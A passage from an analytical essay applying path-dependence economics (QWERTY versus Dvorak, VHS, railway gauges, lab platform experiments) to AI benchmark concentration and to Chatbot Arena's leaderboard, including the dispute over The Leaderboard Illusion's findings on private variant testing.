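Of the evidence here, only the Navy trial suggests a large difference. According to Puffert, Norman later raised his own estimate to about 10%, still far below what Dvorak's supporters had promised. Strong's result is the least favourable to Dvorak, but his typists were already trained on QWERTY. Strong's trial is therefore useful evidence on whether an employer should retrain existing staff, but much weaker evidence on which layout a beginner should learn.

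Liebowitz and Margolis say such results show no clear advantage for Dvorak. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, objects that their own sources give Dvorak leads of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and that leads of that size should be enough to win in a textbook market. The effort of relearning adequately explains why people who could already type did not switch. Beginners have nothing to relearn, so they must choose QWERTY either because they prefer it or because they need to use the same keyboard as everyone else.

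### A layout built for a machine that jammed

Studies of typing speed compare keyboards on machines that do not jam. Kay examined how well QWERTY suited the machine Sholes designed it for. Its 44 typebars hung in a ring, and adjacent ones were the most likely to jam. The typebars for the top two rows of keys alternated around one half of the ring, and those for the bottom two rows alternated around the other. Numbers and punctuation marks separated many letters, but there were only 18 of them for 26 letters, so some letters had to hang side by side. With QWERTY, these are pairs such as C and D or V and G, which are rarely next to each other in English words.

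Kay searched Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, for risky pairs, meaning consecutive letters that were also neighbours in the ring. QWERTY had 146, about one per thousand words, and an alphabetical keyboard had 5,599, about one every 26 words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) gives 2,358 for Dvorak's layout, about one every 61 words. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) repeats the exercise with Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and a Remington model from 1896. QWERTY had 158 risky pairs, Dvorak 5,099 and the alphabetical keyboard 9,649.

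Dvorak's layout would have been a poor choice on this machine. Kay goes further and calls QWERTY close to optimal. A comparison with two other layouts can't show that, although Kay also tried rearranging letters within QWERTY, which usually created more frequent pairs. The counts also assume that every layout would have connected keys to typebars as Sholes did.

Galbraith and Kay argue that Sholes arrived at this arrangement by deliberately putting letters side by side only if they seldom occur together in English. They went through about 600 letters and documents in Densmore's papers in Milwaukee and found only a few minor references to the layout, which they attribute to secrecy. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the QWERTY keyboard in a drawing but claims only mechanical features. A patent on the layout would have revealed the rule to competitors.

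This is possible, but we would also expect silence if the inventors thought the layout was a small matter. In November 1872 Densmore tried a new arrangement and wrote that the change made little or no difference, though it was better to have all the machines alike. Sholes could also have reached the same result without any rule, by moving letters whenever their typebars jammed. The letter counts make it hard to believe that the layout was pure accident, but they don't show whether Sholes followed a principle or arrived at it by patient tinkering. The correspondence does refute the old story that he wanted to slow typists down. He and Densmore worried about speed constantly, and in 1877 Sholes was calculating the effect of a delay of a twelfth of a second per letter.

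Kay changed his mind about what the counts mean for path dependence. In 2011 he took them as support for David, since a good solution to a temporary problem had stayed in use after the problem was gone. In 2025 Galbraith and Kay took them as a reason to stop using QWERTY as an example of path dependence. The earlier reading fits David's tests better, since those tests allow for a well-reasoned early choice. Around 1900 a different design began to replace the ring of hidden typebars, and the reason for the layout disappeared along with the ring. The counts do refute the textbook description of QWERTY as an inferior standard that prevailed by accident, at least for its first decades.

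### Who has to prove what

The economist Deirdre McCloskey put the sceptics' challenge in practical terms by asking why, if a better keyboard exists, an insurance company with 3,000 typists has not found it profitable to adopt it. David called this test circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. He added that the test confuses what is profitable for one firm, in circumstances it has inherited, with what would have been best for everyone.

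Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose that Dvorak is 5% faster and that an experienced typist needs 100 hours to relearn. Someone who types for six hours a day then saves about 17 minutes a day, and the firm recovers the training time after about 350 working days. If its typists tend to leave sooner, it loses money. A school-leaver who has never typed could gain the same 5% without retraining, provided that offices had Dvorak machines. The insurance company would therefore refuse to switch even if a world of Dvorak typists were better than the present one. Its refusal is still evidence about whether retraining existing typists is worthwhile. A large employer can keep much of the benefit of retraining its own staff, so if none of them tries it, the benefit is probably smaller than the cost.

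David also puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks QWERTY is the best keyboard, because economic theory does not generally guarantee that the best option wins under increasing returns. He is right about the theory, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that QWERTY is inefficient, so each side has to support its own claims.

David has to show that another layout could have won and lasted if the early history had gone differently. His evidence about typing schools gives this some support, though it is still unclear how much training the manufacturers provided. Anyone who calls QWERTY inferior has to identify a better layout. Studies of modern keyboards have found layouts that are better by a few per cent. But Dvorak's layout did not exist in the 1880s and 1890s, when offices were settling on QWERTY, and nobody has shown that any keyboard then on sale was superior.

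The claim that typists should later have switched from QWERTY needs evidence that the gain exceeded the cost of retraining. Strong's trial suggests it did not, and Puffert, who broadly agrees with David, accepts that the critics seem to be right on this point. Liebowitz and Margolis also need evidence for their claim that QWERTY won because it was the most effective system, which they infer from the fierce competition among early manufacturers. The inference is plausible, but QWERTY's lead in trained typists would also explain its victory, and they offer no direct evidence to decide between the two explanations.

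### Video recorders and railways

Two home video formats, JVC's VHS and Sony's Betamax, competed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Arthur attributed VHS's victory to feedback in the rental market. Shops stocked more films for the more popular format, and new buyers chose the format with more films. He suggested tentatively that the wrong format had won if, as many people believed, Betamax had the better picture.

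Michael Cusumano and colleagues later found that this feedback was real and explained why Sony eventually gave up. But Puffert relates that the rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead. The early lead came from the companies' decisions. JVC shared its format with several large manufacturers, which together quickly built up production. It also chose a longer playing time over a smaller cassette, while early Betamax tapes could not hold a full American football game. Liebowitz and Margolis take the playing time as proof that VHS won on merit, and they present substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers. The case therefore shows increasing returns, and perhaps path dependence, but not the success of an inferior product.

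Railway gauge is much better evidence for the theory, because railways in different regions provide a comparison that the keyboard lacks. Engineers have usually favoured a gauge wider than Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the model for many early lines, proposed 5 feet 6 inches, so a different hiring decision could have changed the standard. Engineers elsewhere chose other gauges, and these lasted too. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Builders of new lines nearly always copied the gauge of neighbouring lines, whatever their engineers preferred. Where railways later adopted a single gauge, it was always one of the earliest.

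The railway gauge case comes close to passing both of David's tests for path dependence, but it does not show an avoidable error. Puffert attributes the mixture of gauges to builders who could not foresee long-distance traffic. Many engineers would choose a wider track today but do not think conversion is worth the money, and Spain has put off a gauge change estimated to cost 5 billion dollars. The case also gives some support to Liebowitz and Margolis's faith in deliberate coordination, since North American companies standardised quickly once through traffic became valuable.

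Britain's small coal wagons are a harder case for the sceptics. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and returned 24% a year to society. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons stayed until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended them as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. Scott did not work out whether earlier reform of the ownership rules would have been worth the cost, so even this case does not quite prove that the error was avoidable. It does show that a large gain can be missed when those who would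 have to pay for a change are not those who would benefit.

### Choosing platforms in the laboratory

Historical cases leave room for argument about which option was better, but in an experiment the researcher decides. *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested whether people would settle on the worse of two competing platforms, as standard theory allows. According to a summary from Hossain's university (HKUST, 2010), eighty participants in groups of four chose between platforms over 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first third of the time, after which its competitor appeared.

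No group got stuck on the worse platform in any of the sixty contests, a total quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). When the better platform entered second and charged a higher fee, it took four periods to reach 90% of the market. When the worse platform entered second, it attracted some users for two periods and then lost them. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found the same tendency towards the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality.

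Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in exists more in the minds of theorists than in real markets, but a later experiment makes that look premature. In *Platform selection in the lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) first replicated the original result, then raised some of the payoffs that players received when the group had not settled on one platform. This did not change any player's best response to the others' choices, yet coordination broke down. Standard theories of how people choose among several stable outcomes could not explain why. An early monopoly for the worse platform also reduced players' overall earnings in the experiment.

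The experiments also leave out much of what keeps a standard in place. Four people can coordinate a move to a new platform far more easily than hundreds of laboratories can. Participants could tell from the payoffs which platform was better, whereas users of a keyboard or a benchmark may disagree about that for years. Participants also chose again in every period, and switching did not require them to relearn a skill or lose an archive of old results. The experiments are good evidence that a head start alone does not trap a small group with clear information, but they provide little evidence about a large community whose members have invested in the old standard and want different things from a new one.

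### Applying the lessons to benchmarks

The evidence that a new benchmark is better usually comes from the people who made it, as it did with Dvorak's keyboard, so someone without a stake in the benchmark should repeat the comparison. Strong's trial suggests what the comparison should be. He compared retrained typists with typists who had received extra training on the old keyboard. Similarly, a new benchmark should be compared with the old one after someone has spent a similar amount of money correcting its answer key and replacing its leaked questions, because beating a neglected version of the old test does not show that switching is worthwhile.

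Which option is better also depends on when they are compared. QWERTY would have come out ahead on Kay's counts in 1873, while the typing studies show a slight advantage for Dvorak on machines that do not jam. Similarly, a multiple-choice test that today's models have saturated may have been the best available for the models of 2020.

The drawbacks of switching tests are as real as the benefits of a better one, but they vary between users, just as changing keyboard layouts is harder for a trained typist than for a beginner. A new laboratory with no past results can easily adopt a different test. If it still picks the old one, the reason must be the test's quality or the fact that other people use it.

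David warns against judging a standard one repair at a time. Once a standard has caused trouble, each repair tends to look cheaper than a fresh start, so an accountant who takes the present situation as given will approve one after another. To judge whether the field took a wrong turn, one has to add up all the repairs and the losses that users put up with in the meantime. For a benchmark, that total would include every corrected edition and every research decision that a misleading score influenced. The total can be large even when abandoning the benchmark today would not be worthwhile.

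## How comparability favours the benchmark already in use

In Arthur's model, each earlier user of a benchmark adds a fixed amount to its value. In AI research, most of that added value comes from published results, which later users can compare with their own. The first check for lock-in is whether this advantage is so large that a researcher who switches to another benchmark alone loses more than they gain.

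### The cost of going first

Suppose a researcher has a new model, and readers expect to see it compared with ten existing ones. The ten already have published scores on the established benchmark, so the researcher can copy those and run only the new model. On a new benchmark with no published results, the researcher has to run all eleven, even if that benchmark is better in every respect.

The second researcher to use the new benchmark runs only one model, as on the old one, because eleven scores are now available. The first ten papers on the new benchmark take 20 runs in total, compared with 10 on the old one, and the first researcher does all ten extra runs. Once the old benchmark has the ten scores that readers want, further scores save nobody any work, so its advantage levels off.

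The makers of a benchmark may cover part of the initial cost. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, researchers commonly introduce new benchmarks together with new or updated models, so the first outside user will often find some scores to copy. But as better models appear, readers want to see a different ten. Developers keep adding scores to the established benchmark at their own expense, while someone has to pay to keep the new one up to date.

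Copying a score only makes sense if the other researcher ran the test in the same way. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite images and similar data in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*. In 252 cases, at least two papers gave a score for the same model on the same benchmark with the same stated method. The median gap between the highest and lowest score was only 0.1 points, though some of that agreement may come from papers copying the same number. In 47 cases the gap was at least 5 points, and in 18 it was at least 10. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. A careful researcher might therefore rerun all ten older models. That takes eleven runs on either benchmark, so choosing the established one no longer saves any runs.

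Of the papers in the audit, 39% released no weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that others need to run it. Other researchers would have to retrain such a model before testing it on a new benchmark. They will probably leave it out instead, and a table without the best-known rivals may be a bigger drawback than ten extra runs.

### What reviewers ask for

According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), reviewers eventually criticise every machine-learning researcher for not testing a method on some familiar dataset, and over time researchers learn to make safe choices. The paper's example is GLUE, a collection of language tasks. A manual check of papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models found that all of them reported GLUE results.

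Nearly all the successful papers in the check used GLUE. This isn't evidence that leaving GLUE out would have harmed a paper, because the sample contains no papers that reviewers rejected or readers ignored.

Interviews give some direct evidence of this pressure. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. All three who worked on language said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models. Those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Eight people are too few to establish a difference between fields, and the reviewers' expectation concerned models, not benchmarks. Still, the easiest way to compare a method with the best published model is to use a benchmark on which that model already has a score. The contrast also suggests that the penalty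 for leaving an established benchmark depends on a field's customs, since systems and privacy researchers can impress reviewers with a formal proof instead of a comparison with other models.

Researchers also learn tricks that work on only one benchmark. With GLUE, they found that a model did much better on two of the tasks if they first trained it on a third, and this became standard practice. *The Benchmark Lottery* points out that a new method that cannot use such tricks starts at a disadvantage. Established teams therefore have a reason to keep using the benchmark, while outsiders have a reason to look for a different one.

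In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) describe a wider feedback loop. Methods that do well on popular benchmarks attract money, software and researchers' time, which help those methods do even better. They point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which are based on explicit probabilities, would perform with as much investment as neural networks have had. If they are right, the field could get stuck on one type of model even if it changes benchmarks every year.

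### Software and recognition

A benchmark is easier to adopt if its software works. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks of language-model safety and found that only 39% supplied code that worked without changes. Benchmarks with runnable code gathered citations significantly faster than those with no accessible code. Citations had no detectable relationship with code quality, as judged by standard programming measures, but had a correlation of 0.71 with the citation record of a benchmark's most prominent author. Chu and colleagues warn that these findings do not establish cause, and a citation does not mean that anyone ran the test.

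Working code is an advantage for any benchmark, but it brings increasing returns, and so favours the incumbent, only if users improve it over time or build their own procedures around it. A new benchmark can have excellent software on its first day. Shared packages can also make switching easier. Corley and colleagues describe lm-evaluation-harness, which stores many benchmarks in a common format and is the program behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. A laboratory that already has the package can add another of its tests with little work. This favours benchmarks inside the package over those outside it, whatever their age.

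Developers also want scores that people outside the laboratory will recognise, so who else uses a benchmark matters more than how many do. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models no longer have published scores on either benchmark, so the Indian developers have familiar scores but cannot compare them with those of the current leaders. The benchmarks lost much of their value when a handful of companies stopped reporting scores on them, an effect that Arthur's model does not capture because it gives every user the same weight. A few prominent users could probably also start a move to a new benchmark.

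Benchmarks may also be less well known among outsiders than developers assume. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, five of whom had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards. One said that an MMLU score of 68% or 72% meant nothing to them, and seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. The general public is unlikely to know more than computer scientists do.

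### How unevenly researchers use datasets

If comparability draws researchers to the same benchmarks, a few benchmarks should account for most use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tested this with data for 2015 to 2020 from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. The study covered 133 research communities, each working on a task such as facial recognition or sentiment analysis. Their 26,691 papers used 2,063 datasets 49,008 times in total.

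To measure concentration, Koch and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a community uses $n$ datasets, dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses and the average is $\bar{x}$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

They then multiplied the result by $n/(n-1)$, because the plain formula is biased in small samples. The corrected coefficient is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they use only one. Four datasets with 24, 10, 4 and 2 uses, for example, have a coefficient of 0.60.

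The median community in 2020 had a coefficient of 0.60. A statistical model that adjusted for each community's size and age estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language research, and it reversed in some versions of the model. When Koch and colleagues included smaller communities, the difference between language and other fields was no longer statistically significant.

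In a separate analysis of 43,140 dataset uses, more than half were of datasets from just twelve institutions. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets borrowed from other tasks. In the median community, 62.5% of the datasets were made for its own task, yet borrowed datasets accounted for about 58% of the use. In image generation, only about 7% of papers used a dataset designed for that purpose. Comparability would explain why researchers chose familiar datasets over purpose-built ones, although the borrowed datasets may also have been larger or better.

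The rise in the Gini coefficient is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. Suppose researchers in the four-dataset example create four more datasets and use each once. The coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.70, although the most popular dataset's share of all uses falls from 60% to 55%. Part of the measured increase could therefore come from a growing number of datasets that hardly anyone used. Koch and colleagues found the same trend with an index based on entropy, but little-used datasets affect that index in the same way. The share of uses that went to the top few datasets each year would be a better measure of convergence.

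*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks from the same catalogue. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates. In language research, the most popular 10% of datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in vision the top 5% matched the other 95%.

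The Papers With Code catalogue may have missed users of many benchmarks that appear neglected. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited a sample of datasets and estimated that the catalogue contained about a third of the papers with record-setting results. That estimate depends on 14 papers in the sample, so the true share could be from about a fifth to more than half. The catalogue covers prominent work better. Koch and colleagues found that it included 59% of the papers from ten leading conferences, and that those papers had received 89% of the citations. The uneven popularity of benchmarks is probably real, but the number with almost no users is less certain.

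### Usage data from 2025 and 2026

Newer figures come from studies of particular fields and do not show a general move towards fewer benchmarks. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers 517 papers on systems that suggest products or films. These papers use 270 datasets, but a few dominate and the rest each appear in few papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracks datasets from 2020 to 2025 and finds that use of ImageNet, long the most popular in vision, peaked in 2022.

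Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied a registry of 248 language-model benchmarks. They did not measure use directly, but estimated influence from citations and from how many programmers had bookmarked the code. Influence was concentrated in a few institutions. They estimated that concentration among benchmarks fell by about 14% a year, but the data were also consistent with no change.

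Satellite-image models are the clearest exception to convergence. The 152 papers that Corley and colleagues audited used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of the evaluations. More than a third of the papers with usable data shared no benchmark with the field's top ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Yet the Gini coefficient was 0.51, not far below Koch and colleagues' median, so a field can have a fairly high coefficient without a dominant benchmark.

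These researchers would benefit from common tests as much as anyone, and Corley and colleagues call the lack of them a coordination failure. Several things may have kept the benefit of choosing a test that others already use small. The models work with different sensors and regions, so researchers have reasons to prefer different tests. The field has no shared evaluation program, and scores copied from other papers are unreliable. In Arthur's terms, tastes differ widely and each earlier user adds little to a test's value for the next. A field can therefore fail to settle on a common benchmark, which is the opposite problem to lock-in.

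### Other explanations for concentration

Researchers may use the same few benchmarks because those benchmarks are better. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. The popular ones typically served two kinds of task instead of one, and 35% had a dedicated leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Serving several tasks makes a dataset more useful, but it also attracts more users, and so provides more results to compare with. These features don't measure the quality of the questions or labels. Prominent authors may make better tests, or their tests may attract attention regardless of quality.

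Good data can also be expensive. Koch and colleagues mention medical records and logs from self-driving cars, which few institutions have. This could explain much of the dominance of the twelve institutions without any feedback among users. They also suggest that language data may be easier to collect, which would fit the weaker trend in language research. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) add that a carefully designed benchmark is much harder to make than a fashionable one that will soon saturate, yet brings its makers no more recognition in the short term. Good alternatives to established benchmarks may therefore be scarce.

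One dataset can also become more popular than its rivals, and stay so, even when nobody would lose by choosing another. A student looking for a dataset is likely to find the one that appears in the most papers, use it, and make it slightly easier for the next student to find.

Cebrian and colleagues built popularity of this kind into a computer simulation. Each arriving user either created a benchmark or chose an existing one, with a strong preference for popular ones. When no new benchmarks were created, one took over. They report that a standard index of concentration fell below 0.2 once at least one arrival in 10,000 created a benchmark. This threshold is hard to believe because each run had 10,000 arrivals, so that rate would produce about one new benchmark, and the index cannot fall below 0.2 with fewer than six in use. The simulation also assumes that people prefer popular benchmarks,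 so it cannot show whether they do so because leaving would put them at a disadvantage.

### Reporting on several benchmarks at once

Unlike a typist, who uses one keyboard at a time, a researcher can report results on the old and new benchmarks in the same table. Using several tests is already normal. The papers that Koch and colleagues studied used about 1.8 datasets each, papers on recommender systems used about 2.9, and papers on satellite images used about 7 benchmarks. These figures come from different fields and different ways of counting, so they don't show a trend.

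This greatly reduces the work of going first. Suppose each researcher reports on the old benchmark as usual and also runs only their own model on the new one. After ten papers, the new benchmark has its ten baselines without anyone having had to run eleven models.

| What the first ten papers report | Most runs for any one paper | Runs for all ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark only | 1 | 10 |
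| New benchmark only | 11 | 20 |
| Both, with only the paper's own model on the new one | 2 | 20 |

The total work is the same as for a direct switch, but it is spread evenly. The researchers still have to agree on which new benchmark to add. If ten researchers add ten different ones, each new benchmark gets only one score. The first few researchers also gain little, since they have no other scores to compare their new results with. Reporting on both benchmarks lets a new one come into use but doesn't displace the old one, because reviewers can keep asking for scores that researchers still report.

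Freiesleben and Zezulka also note that when there are many benchmarks to choose from, researchers can pick the ones on which their own model does best. *The Benchmark Lottery* ranked 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, and six different models came first across the 70 sets. A reviewer who insists on a familiar benchmark may be guarding against researchers choosing benchmarks that favour their model, so the pressure to conform has a benefit as well as a drawback.

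On this evidence, benchmarks only partly pass the first check. Published scores make a benchmark more valuable to the next user, and a researcher who drops the familiar test altogether may be at a disadvantage, especially where reviewers expect comparisons with the best models. But the advantage levels off, and a researcher can add a new benchmark with one more run. The case is weaker still for companies announcing a model. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in release announcements were used by only one developer, so comparison with rivals cannot be the main reason for choosing them.

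### Data that could separate the explanations

Better usage records would help first. A citation often shows only that the researcher knew of the benchmark. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) offers a stricter method, which counts a paper only if its full text contains a numerical result for the benchmark. Records should also distinguish scores researchers copied from scores they produced themselves, as Corley and colleagues recommend. If researchers rerun most baselines anyway, being able to copy scores cannot be what keeps them on the old benchmark.

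The explanations also imply different responses to changing circumstances. If comparability matters most, use of a benchmark should rise after somebody publishes scores for ten well-known models on it, even though the test itself hasn't changed. If researchers choose on quality, use should fall after someone exposes serious errors and recover after a correction. If the price of data is the main cause, concentration should decline in fields where data become cheap to produce.

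A funder could test the effect of comparability by taking a group of new benchmarks, paying for ten baselines on a randomly chosen half, and publicising all the benchmarks equally. A difference in later use would then come from the baselines and not from the quality of the tests or the fame of their makers.

Researchers could use conference records to estimate the penalty in peer review for leaving out the established benchmark. They could compare the review scores of similar submissions with and without it, and count how often reviewers asked for it. A randomised experiment would be more convincing, because authors may leave out a familiar test when their method performs badly on it. Researchers could randomly assign each reviewer one of two versions of the same paper, one with results on the established benchmark and the other with equally strong results on a newer test.

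## Leaderboards as platforms with network effects

A researcher can usually download a benchmark and run it without asking anyone, but a leaderboard has an owner who decides which models to list and how to score them. Developers submit models because people read the ranking, and people read it because it includes the models they care about. Economists call this kind of business a two-sided platform because growth on either side makes it more useful to the other.

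A leaderboard's owner can change its tests without losing its users. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks publicly downloadable models, with six harder ones. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that the new ranking looked very different from the old one. Developers kept submitting models, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists about 4,580 entries in the new version's results. A field can drop a benchmark and stay on the same platform, so lock-in to a platform has to be shown separately from lock-in to a benchmark.

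### Chatbot Arena and its ratings

Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking site for language models, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, now named Arena. In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only as A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and then learns the models' names.

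Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the votes become ratings. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner of a match from the difference in strength. On the chess-style scale that the site uses, the chance that a visitor prefers model A to model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}},$$

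where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, the chance is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 64\%$. Leaving ties aside, the lower-rated model still wins 36 votes out of 100. Two models don't have to meet for the site to compare them, as long as a chain of other matches connects them.

A precise rating takes many votes. Suppose a new model meets opponents of about its own strength whose ratings are well established. After $n$ votes, its win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and near even odds each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. The 95% margin of error is about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 12 points after 3,000. In early 2024 the site received between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day. At 1,500 a day, a new model that appears in a fifth of the matches would get 3,000 votes in ten days. On a rival site with a tenth of the visitors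 it would need 100 days, by which time its developer may have replaced it.

A long list of models helps too. A rating compares a model with the others on the site, so a rival that offers ten models can place a new one only among those ten. Free access to many models also attracts voters. Chiang and colleagues offered more than 50 for this purpose, and by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, from about two years after the launch, reports over 3 million votes and 400 public models. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that votes had passed 10 million by June 2026.

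The advantage levels off, as it does for published benchmark scores. Going from 3,000 to 12,000 votes only halves the margin of error, so a rival can produce usable ratings without matching Arena's total. But Arena can also get votes from people who came to chat with a single model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 the company began to turn 10% of these chats into matches between two models, and that the votes have counted since May. The company had to correct them for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the earlier replies.

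### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argue that Arena's operators gave a few large developers advantages that distorted the ranking. They examined data on 2 million matches involving 243 models from 42 developers, and collected about 5,800 more matches from the site to identify unreleased models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had asked in November 2024 why one of its models appeared so rarely.

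Developers could test unreleased models on the site under code names and publish only the one with the best rating. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta shortly before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from universities. Picking the highest of several ratings inflates the result even if the models are identical, because every rating contains some luck. With 1,000 votes per model, the highest rating among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

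To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

Large developers also got more data. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt visitors send it. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of the matches, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka.

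Singh and colleagues then trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Taking part in Arena may therefore help a developer score higher there, which gives even a company that cares little about the site's readers a reason to stay.

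Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that, without any notice, had almost stopped appearing in matches, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Open models made up 64% of the 205 but only about half of all models on the site.

### The reply and the later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The company said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the paper had understated it as 8.8%. The 8.8% figure excludes open-weight models. With them included, the paper's own numbers give 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

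LMArena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported two inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. That estimate is reasonable for luck alone, since the same rough calculation as before gives about 14 points for 50 identical models.

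Real variants differ, however. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best is about 40 points above the average, and its lead will hold up as new votes come in. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site has helped a developer find its best model, but that is true only if voters' taste is a good guide to quality.

Llama 4 gives reason for doubt. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version on LMArena's leaderboard, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. dig.watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. LMArena added the public version to the site and promised to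 revise its rules.

LMArena also fairly objected to the training experiment on the grounds that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so a gain there does not establish an equal gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that the two rankings are 98.6% correlated, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

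Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, show how far the company has followed them.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
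| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Favour the matches that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

The public list dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena now also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release. This corrects for lucky scores but not for models tuned to please voters. Developers who want a score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, a rule that would have excluded Meta's entry.

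Arena may have become less generous with its data. In mid-2025 the company promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* promises only "a fraction of the data collected", which may or may not include every vote. A rival with the full set of votes could use them to rate older models and save its own visitors' votes for new ones.

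Arena has adopted the recommendations that least affect its business. AI laboratories are among the customers for its paid analysis of model performance, which had reached annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026, as Constantin reports. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive to the laboratories.

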